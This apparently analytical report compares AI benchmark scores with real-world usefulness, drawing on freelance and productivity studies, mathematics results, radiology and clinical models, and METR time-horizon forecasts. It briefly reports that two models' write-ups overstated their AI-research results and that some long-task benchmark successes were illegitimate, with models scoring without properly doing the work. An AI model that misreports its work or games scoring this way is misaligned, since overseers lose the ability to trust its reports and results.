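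These reports have no comparison group, and companies are less likely to write about rewrites they abandoned. The time saved at GitHub is also the engineer's own estimate, and the developers in METR's study misjudged their time saving by 39 percentage points. But that error is small compared with the saving claimed at GitHub. Even if a team would have needed only six months, one engineer with agents finished sooner.

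One likely reason for the contrast with METR's first trial is that engineers rewriting a program can check the new version by running it and the old one on the same inputs and comparing the results. The old code also contains much of the kind of knowledge that METR's developers had in their heads. The models were also more than a year newer, so the kind of task can't explain the whole difference.

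### Paid work: samples and whole projects

Two benchmarks are designed to measure paid work directly, and the same model can do very well on one and very badly on the other. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 professions, according to The Decoder (2025). Experts compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 complete freelance projects, such as a set of architectural drawings or an animated advertisement. The projects came from 358 freelancers on the job platform Upwork, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the human's.

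OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional on 84.9% of GDPval tasks, according to LLM Benchmark Watch's *OpenAI GPT-5.5 GA + agentic coding/math SOTA crushing Claude 4.7*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the same model completed 6.3% of RLI projects to the required standard. The GDPval figure comes from a news aggregator that gets the model's release date wrong by almost four months, but an error of a few points would hardly matter to a gap this large.

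Both benchmarks compare AI with a paid professional, so the standard is similar and most of the difference must come from the tasks. More than 80% of GDPval's deliverables are PDF, Excel and other non-text files, and The Decoder suggests that neat formatting may influence the graders, since the advantage disappears in plain text. RLI projects often need 3D models, video or audio, and one bad file can make a whole project fail. Early models failed most often because of amateurish work (45.6% of failures) or missing or truncated parts (35.7%).

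The best RLI score rose from 2.5% when the benchmark came out to 15.8% when Claude Fable 5 was tested less than a year later. Scale Labs now lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92%, so even the leading model fails almost four projects in five.

GDPval results now usually appear as ratings of models against each other. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives scores on GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation by the testing company Artificial Analysis that uses the Elo scale from chess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 254 points above GPT-5.5, which means it should win about 81% of comparisons between the two. Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra's approximate rating below is calculated from that gap.

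| Model | GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | RLI projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,494 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,600 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,760 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 1,703 | 20.8% |

The first three models rank in the same order on both measures, but GPT-6 Astra breaks the pattern. Artificial Analysis noticed that it took 24 steps per GDPval task, against 45 for its predecessor, so it may have done less work on those tasks. An Elo rating also doesn't measure whether a client would accept the work, because it only compares models.

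The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both versions of a project and decides whether the client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set the judge's threshold so that it accepted work from four older models at the same rate as the human evaluators, 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
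|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but its estimate of how much they could do was two to three times too high. Clinical models often fail in the same way on new patients, with calibration worsening before ranking does. One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows how a judge can overestimate a model. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. A forecaster who calibrated an automated grader on last year's models would have predicted a jump in usefulness that was mostly due to the grader's errors.

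The scoring rule can matter as much as the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 18.1% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, in OpenAI's table, but 60% in Artificial Analysis's own implementation. In *Snorkel AI's Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which tests long professional tasks, the leading model passes 45.9% of tasks but averages a score of 77.4%. The pass rate is the more relevant figure for a user who needs finished work.

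RLI is closer to paid work than most benchmarks, but it isn't a field study. It uses completed projects with full briefs and excludes any that required talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on RLI and GDPval to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can take over a profession. The freelance market may also change while RLI, which is built from old Upwork projects, stays the same. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work, and that clients were combining tasks in new ways.

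### Do stronger models make workers more productive?

Most field studies test one tool, but *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) compared 13 language models, which makes it one of the few experiments that bear directly on trends. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions that took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly gave each participant one of the models or no AI. Expert graders marked the work from 0 to 7. An acceptable submission earned $15, and one graded 5 or higher earned another $15.

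Access to any AI raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 and earnings per minute, including bonuses, by 146%. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, or roughly two minutes on a 25-minute task. Field gains therefore followed model progress, but slowly. The time horizon more than triples in a year at the rate Kwa and colleagues measured, while three years of 8% cuts would reduce the time per task by only 22%.

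AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing but by only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The participants had only a text chatbot, so a current agent that can operate the software would probably narrow this difference.

Merali found that when the models worked alone, the quality of their output rose steadily with the computing power used to train them, but the output of workers using the models did not improve as the models did. Merali attributes this to people stopping once the work seems good enough. The payment scheme may have encouraged them to stop, since a grade above 5 earned nothing extra. However, the average grade was below 4, so most workers still had a reason to improve. Someone who tested only the models would have predicted an improvement that did not appear in the finished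 work. The result resembles the trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who were using it.

The results for translation are less discouraging. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Merali (2024) gave each of 300 professional translators one of 13 models or no model. Every tenfold increase in training compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations, with much larger gains for less skilled translators. In the later study, a tenfold increase cut the time by only 6.3%. Better models may have helped more in translation because a translator has the whole source text and can check each sentence against it.

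*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI improved gradually across most text-based tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. The study drew on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering AI output on over 6,000 tasks. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 knowledge workers at Boston Consulting Group, found that AI improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about equally hard. Together, the studies suggest that progress can be smooth on average and still be hard to predict for a given job.

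### Mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of benchmark gains carrying over to real work. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. On Tier 4, its hardest part, GPT-5.5 scored 72.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83%, according to OpenAI's July 2026 release table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% and had already helped solve long-open problems.

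On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post (djbinder, 2026), ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

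The model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI*, so it made progress on about 9% of them. On a benchmark, 9% would look like failure, and in a hospital a tool that was right 9% of the time would overwhelm the staff with false alarms, as version 1 of the Epic model did at a PPV of 12%. A mathematician can discard the other 91% with little loss, provided there is an easy way to tell which proofs are right. According to the Xena Project (2026), about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

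An open mathematical problem is also unusually similar to a benchmark question. Its statement contains everything the solver needs and means the same thing to everyone. Unlike in medicine, the solver doesn't depend on a patient to describe the problem, and a proof is correct whether or not anyone acts on it. The main difference from a benchmark question is that no one knows the answer yet.

AI models have done less well at AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are hard to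 interpret for the same reason as those of a sepsis model whose inputs include the antibiotic order.

A few months earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on an internal index of tasks from AI research, such as debugging and speeding up code. The model could apparently do parts of the job more often than the whole job. Two models and one method are weak evidence for a general conclusion, though, and an agent needs to find only one good method for the effort to be worthwhile.

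### Which tasks keep their scores

The cases differ in many ways at once, so the table below is only a rough sorting.

| Task | Is everything needed supplied? | How to check the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes | A computer can check many proofs | Proofs of long-open problems followed the benchmark gains |
| Rewriting a program | Mostly, in the old code | Compare with the old program | Very large reported savings, no control group |
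| Fixing an open-source project | Partly | Tests, then a maintainer's judgement | Acceptance 24 points below the benchmark score |
| Completing a freelance project | Yes, in a written brief | An expert has to open the files | 6% for a model that scored 85% on GDPval |
| Inventing a training method | Yes | Slow and costly experiments | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |

Complete inputs are clearly not enough, because freelance projects and the training method also had them. But they still matter, since in Ling's experiment, models that had to ask for the facts of a medical case scored 17 points lower than models given all of them.

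Ease of checking separates the cases better and explains most of what looks like tolerance for error. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time, and each attempt is independent. After 22 attempts it has a 90% chance of at least one correct answer, but this helps only a user who can recognise the correct one. Real attempts are not independent, since models fail some tasks every time, so repetition helps less than this. Checking also has to take less time or money than doing the work. A training experiment gives an answer, but it may cost hundreds of dollars, and the agent has to report the result honestly.

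Results are harder to predict when a person acts on the model's output, and they can be better or worse than expected. Members of the public did worse than the chatbots they consulted, and METR's developers did worse than they would have without AI. In the Swedish breast screening trial, however, radiologists with AI found more cancers than two radiologists without it, although most such software had been less accurate than a single radiologist. Checking the AI's output was harder for the developers than for the radiologists, because the developers had to read, test and often rewrite code for a project they already knew better than the model did.

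## Past forecasts and the argument over what medicine shows

Some AI forecasts are now old enough to show how well people have predicted benchmark scores and what would follow from them.

### The radiology forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes a slightly more cautious version, in which Hinton added, "It might be ten years."

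The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Deep learning had become famous for classifying images, which seemed to be radiologists' job. Medical results soon appeared to support Hinton. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2017 model called CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 700 radiology models.

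Radiologists nevertheless became more numerous and better paid. The number practising in the US rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts average pay in 2025 at $571,000 and counts 7,469 job postings in May 2026. Mousa gives a lower pay figure, $520,000, still 48% higher than in 2015. US consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the real increase was closer to 10%.

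AI use grew too. A 2024 investigation that Mousa cites found that 48% of radiologists used AI in their practice. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* lists common uses such as deciding which scans to read first, improving image quality and helping to summarise reports, all of which leave the radiologist to read the scan.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, and the advice could have done serious damage. Training programmes offered 1,090 places in 2010 and 1,449 in 2025. At about 1,200 places a year, a five-year halt in training would have left the US with up to 6,000 fewer radiologists, equal to nearly one in six of those practising in 2022.

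In May 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. To explain the error further, he said in a June 2026 interview that faster reading had led to more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who interpreted scans and never talked to people (Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, 2026). He still expects AI to read nearly all scans "in the end", but nobody can check that forecast because it has no date.

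### Which parts of the forecast failed

The claim about image reading came closest to being right. In September 2026, within Hinton's ten years, Alibaba's research institute and a hospital in Hangzhou published RADAR, a model that identifies 146 conditions on abdominal CT scans taken with a contrast dye. It had an average AUROC of 0.913 on nearly 40,000 examinations, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report. On scans from 300 patients, it performed better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists. This was one type of scan, though, and in practice radiologists also use a patient's history and blood tests.

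Good trial results had already misled American radiologists once. In trials in the 1990s, radiologists found cancers more accurately when early computer programs marked suspicious spots on mammograms. The FDA approved the software in 1998, Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists used it on about 74% of US mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 community clinics, in which the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer.

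A 2004 experiment suggests one reason. Specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group who read the same films without the prompts found 68%. The difference was largest for cancers the software had missed, so the doctors may have taken the lack of a prompt to mean that the film was clear. Two decades later, radiologists in the Swedish trial found more cancers with AI than without it, so the failure of the old software was a poor guide to what its successors could do.

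In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, teaching and advising other doctors. With RADAR's help, the radiologists in its test took 30.7% less time per case. If AI saved that much on every scan, it would free about 11% of a radiologist's day (0.36 × 0.307). Radiologists who work remotely probably spend more of their day on images, so AI would save them more time.

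Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. If all of a radiologist's work grows in proportion to the caseload, an 11% saving followed by a 25% rise leaves the radiologist with 11% more work than before (0.89 × 1.25 ≈ 1.11).

Cheaper or faster scans can cause some of the extra demand. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Across the US, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008, and Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs to the change. But demand also grows as the population ages and more people have insurance, so AI can't be the cause of all the growth.

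**Regulation.** Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". The AuntMinnie commentary *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this.

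If Katz is right, the rules are holding back models that are good enough, but the rules also reflect doubts about the models. The FDA sets a higher bar for software that works without a doctor, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. Permission may not lead to wide use, either. IDx-DR, the software for diabetic eye disease, can diagnose without a doctor, and its maker covers claims for misdiagnosis when clinics follow the label. Yet Mousa says autonomous models are still used too little to make a difference.

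### The 2025 forecasting survey

Hinton was only one forecaster, and his prediction combined several questions. The AI Digest, a publication on AI progress, ran a better test by asking 421 people to forecast specific numbers for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with the organisers. The forecasters were unusually bullish about AI, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

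| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
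| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The last column covers forecasters who also gave a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges would have contained it. The share that did averages 81% across the five benchmarks and 65% across the two real-world questions. Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, so the 86% for that benchmark may be out of date.

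The near-perfect median forecast on FrontierMath owes something to luck, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the outcome among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

Forecasters also erred in both directions on real-world measures. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, while public concern was less than a third of its median forecast. Part of the revenue error arose because forecasters started from an outdated figure, when the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the right starting figure, but it grew 4.8-fold.

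The revenue forecast would have been worse if a forecaster had lowered it on the assumption, drawn from medical results, that real-world effects always lag behind scores. But revenue is only a rough measure of usefulness, because companies may pay for tools that turn out not to help. The survey also covered a single year and had only two real-world measures of this kind.

Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give people with little training much help in creating such a threat.

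### A forecast overtaken in weeks

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, underestimated progress in 2026. On 14 January she forecast that by the end of the year the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks, with a central range of 15 to 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by December.

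METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast had been much too conservative. She raised it to more than 100 hours, about two doublings higher.

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra gives a more concrete reason for her revision. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Both forecasts will be hard to check because they exceed 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

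### What critics of benchmarks take from medicine

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite the Epic Sepsis Model in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that new methods such as language models affect the economy only after companies have turned them into products and organisations have learned to use them. They think this takes decades, even if the methods improve very quickly. Electric power didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories.

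They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They argue that nobody can easily anticipate every situation a complex model will face, and Epic's developers had let their model learn from doctors' antibiotic orders. They also compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

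The sepsis tool doesn't fit this argument well. Version 1 was a logistic regression, one of those old techniques, so modern complexity did not cause its failure. It also spread quickly, reaching hundreds of hospitals before the first independent test. The old mammography software reached three-quarters of US mammograms within 12 years of approval without helping to find more cancers. Despite the high stakes, both weak tools were easy to adopt, since one came with the hospital's records system and the other brought in extra payments.

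The sepsis tool is better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's other main claim, that benchmarks don't measure usefulness in the real world. They note that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that the exam mostly tests knowledge and is a poor measure of the ability to do legal work. They argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work. Tests of people can have the same weakness. Mousa describes a study of 27 radiologists whose accuracy on a standard set of mammograms had almost no correlation with their accuracy on real patients.

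Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is out of date in some fields. They wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, but in 2026 engineers went on to use agents to rewrite whole programs. Mathematics is an exception to their rule about easily measured tasks, because benchmark gains there carried over to open problems.

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) claim that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is general. They list 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law, and give three causes: a score may measure the wrong thing, a short-term gain may not last, and an average may hide failures for some groups of people.

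A widely used type of algorithm predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of automatically enrolled patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem, because the algorithm was predicting cost rather than need.

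They define an AI system's usefulness as the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal:

U = C(after) − C(before)

C is the person's ability. The "before" value can be what the person could do before ever using the system, or what the person can do without it now. Suppose a doctor finds polyps in 28% of patients before the hospital buys AI. A year later, the doctor finds them in 30% with AI and in 22% without it. The gain is 2 points by the first definition and 8 by the second. The Polish colonoscopy study, in which doctors did worse without AI after their hospitals had introduced it, suggests that the choice of definition could matter in practice.

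The list can't show how common the gap is. Mondal and Bhardwaj don't explain how they chose the cases, and they define each one as a system that scored well on a benchmark and then failed at what mattered. That definition excludes successes such as the Swedish breast screening trial. Twenty-eight failures would be alarming if there had been 40 deployments, but not if there had been 4,000. Some of the cases are not failed AI deployments. One is an inference from memory research that AI summaries may harm learning, and another concerns false alarms from heart monitors in intensive care. The stated number of cases also varies within the paper, from 24 to 28.

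### Replies to the medical comparison

Clinical models are much narrower than the general models that forecasters follow. Mousa notes that most radiology models look for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. RADAR suggests that a clinical model can be broader. Its developers trained it on more than 400,000 scans and their reports, without asking doctors to mark up images by hand, and the abstract of *RADAR* reports that it performed well in tests at outside centres.

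The related reply that clinical models had too little training data is weaker. Epic built version 1 from more than 400,000 patient encounters, and the model still failed at Michigan. Breadth doesn't solve everything either, since general language models in Ling's experiment diagnosed fewer cases correctly when they had to ask for the facts than when they were given them.

Models can also improve quickly between versions, so an old failure may be weak evidence about current ones. Version 2 of the Epic model ranked patients much better than version 1, although most of its alerts were still false. *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026) reports that RADAR's developers raised its average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.95 within days of publication.

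Another reply is that hospitals adopt AI slowly because of law and liability, so slow adoption is weak evidence of what the models can do. Machines have taken over much faster elsewhere. On Facebook, according to Mousa, they make 94% of decisions about which posts to remove or restrict. The legal argument works well for radiologist numbers, which depend on who may sign a report, but less well for the sepsis model, whose low AUROC did not depend on regulation.

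Tests can also understate what a model can do if the tester gives it poor instructions or tools. Some forecasters expected slow progress on OSWorld because they thought it required models to understand what is on a screen, but a model can do many of its tasks without the graphical interface. Cotra reports that agents have completed some very precisely specified programs, such as a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months. She thinks their time horizon on such work is already over 100 hours, far above the 12 hours METR measured. A better questioning strategy also helped in Ling's medical cases.

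This objection hardly applies to a sepsis model, which has fixed inputs and no instructions that could be improved, although a hospital can retrain it on local data. It is serious for general models, but people using them in the field also need good instructions and tools, and members of the public using a chatbot often had neither.

### Capability and adoption

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing capability forecasts with adoption forecasts. A capability forecast is about what a model can do, such as find a cancer on a scan, under stated conditions. An adoption forecast is about how many people will use it, for what, and with what effect on jobs or spending. Hinton's claim that deep learning would read images better than radiologists was about capability, but his advice to stop training radiologists also depended on adoption and on how much of the job is image reading.

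Narayanan's slides pair each stage with its own kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure methods, experiments with people measure products, surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators show whether organisations have changed how they work. A survey can mislead if it counts only users. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but their use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

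Adoption also has effects that benchmark scores do not predict. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI companions surprised most observers and that the widely predicted manipulation of elections has not happened.

Which forecast matters depends on the question. A hospital deciding how many radiologists to train needs to forecast adoption, and medicine offers good evidence that adoption can lag far behind ability or run ahead of it. Someone worried that a model could help build a biological weapon needs to forecast capability, because a single user may be enough to cause harm. Slow adoption by hospitals does not reduce that risk, so the useful medical evidence is about whether a model's test score measured a real ability.

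Narayanan and Kapoor would object that AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment, so slow adoption limits the danger too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes their view that AI is merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. AI research is a hard case for the slow-adoption argument, because the companies that build the models can use them in their own work without waiting for a regulator or a customer. Cotra puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10%.

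## How to put the gap into a forecast

Forecasts of general AI capabilities usually start from METR's time horizon. To apply the clinical evidence to these forecasts, a forecaster needs to know how far the horizon overstates what a model can do in real work and whether that overstatement is growing.

### The trend in late 2026

METR rebuilt its task suite in January 2026. On the new tasks, the time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223), according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days (107 to 161). The old tasks gave an estimate of 165 days for the period since 2023, so changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

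The forecast starts from the longest horizon that METR has measured within the reliable range of its tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The table extends the line from there to 167 hours, the working month that Kwa and colleagues chose as their threshold.

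| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 131 days | June 2027 |
| 12 hours | 196 days | February 2028 |
| 5.3 hours | 131 days | November 2027 |
| 66 hours | 131 days | July 2026 |

Even the slower rate gives a date more than a year before the 2025 paper's mid-2029 estimate, because recent models have exceeded the old trend. The last date has already passed, and METR's tasks could not have shown whether it was right, because they don't measure reliably above 16 hours.

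*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does this calculation more formally, with crossing dates for a working day, week, month and year. It resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range for each date. That range reflects which models are in the sample, but not uncertainty about METR's tasks. The paper calls its dates an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

### Weak points in the measurement

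METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its suite that would take a person more than eight hours, and it relied on estimates for the rest. Across all 228 tasks in the suite, 29% have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on the estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raises them by 28% to 47%.

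The two results are consistent because if every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without getting steeper. The doubling time changes only if the error grows with the length of the task. That could happen if METR had timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and understate recent progress. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

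Nguyen and Fithian looked at whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relation between human time and difficulty from the data, and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially. But the relation could flatten again or become steeper on tasks longer than those in the suite, and a line fitted to shorter tasks wouldn't show the change.

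They also found that task length leaves a lot unexplained. If length alone decided a model's chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures. The real share was 83%, so a model's result depends heavily on which task it gets. Length is a poor guide in some fields, such as video understanding, where METR tried the method and found only a weak link between human time and AI success.

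Some of the successes are also false. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate, meaning the model got the score without properly doing the task. METR checks suspicious runs and rescores them before it publishes a horizon, so the published figures should already exclude the cases it caught.

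The criticism closest to the clinical evidence is that a program scores all these tasks. METR has found that scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It also expects horizons in different kinds of paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

METR has begun to test models on the kind of work that its earlier tasks left out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the results. This weakness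 in judgement matters for forecasts of automated AI research because research involves choosing what to study, and nobody can mark that choice quickly.

### Benchmarks and gaps

One well-known forecast tried to include the gap explicitly. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, drew on *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which predicted when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". The company could run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, and each copy would do the coding in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

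In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, forecasters first predict when models will saturate a benchmark. They then list the ways in which real work is harder and estimate how long AI will take to close each gap. One forecast used five of the seven open-ended machine learning problems in RE-Bench as its benchmark and counted a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, as saturation. (The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours.) Fitting an S-shaped curve to the record scores gave a saturation date in 2026.

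The table gives each forecaster's median for each gap, in months at the 2024 pace of AI progress. Two forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied the last column.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests supplied, only a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
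| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters expected the gaps to take less calendar time than these sums, because they thought AI would speed up research and close the later gaps faster. The sums are also rough, since each median has a very wide range around it. Lifland's range for working without supplied tests is 0.8 to 45 months. The method's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

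The method makes forecasters name the differences between a test and a job, so critics can dispute each one separately. But clinical teams have often been unable to name the differences in advance. The kidney model's developers learned only from a silent run that the balance of left and right kidneys mattered. Ötles and colleagues had to swap groups of inputs one by one to find that the medication history from earlier stays caused most of the performance gap. Lifland allowed 5.5 of his 42.5 months for anything he had not thought of, which looks low given the clinical record. The gaps may also overlap, in which case adding them up makes the forecast too late.

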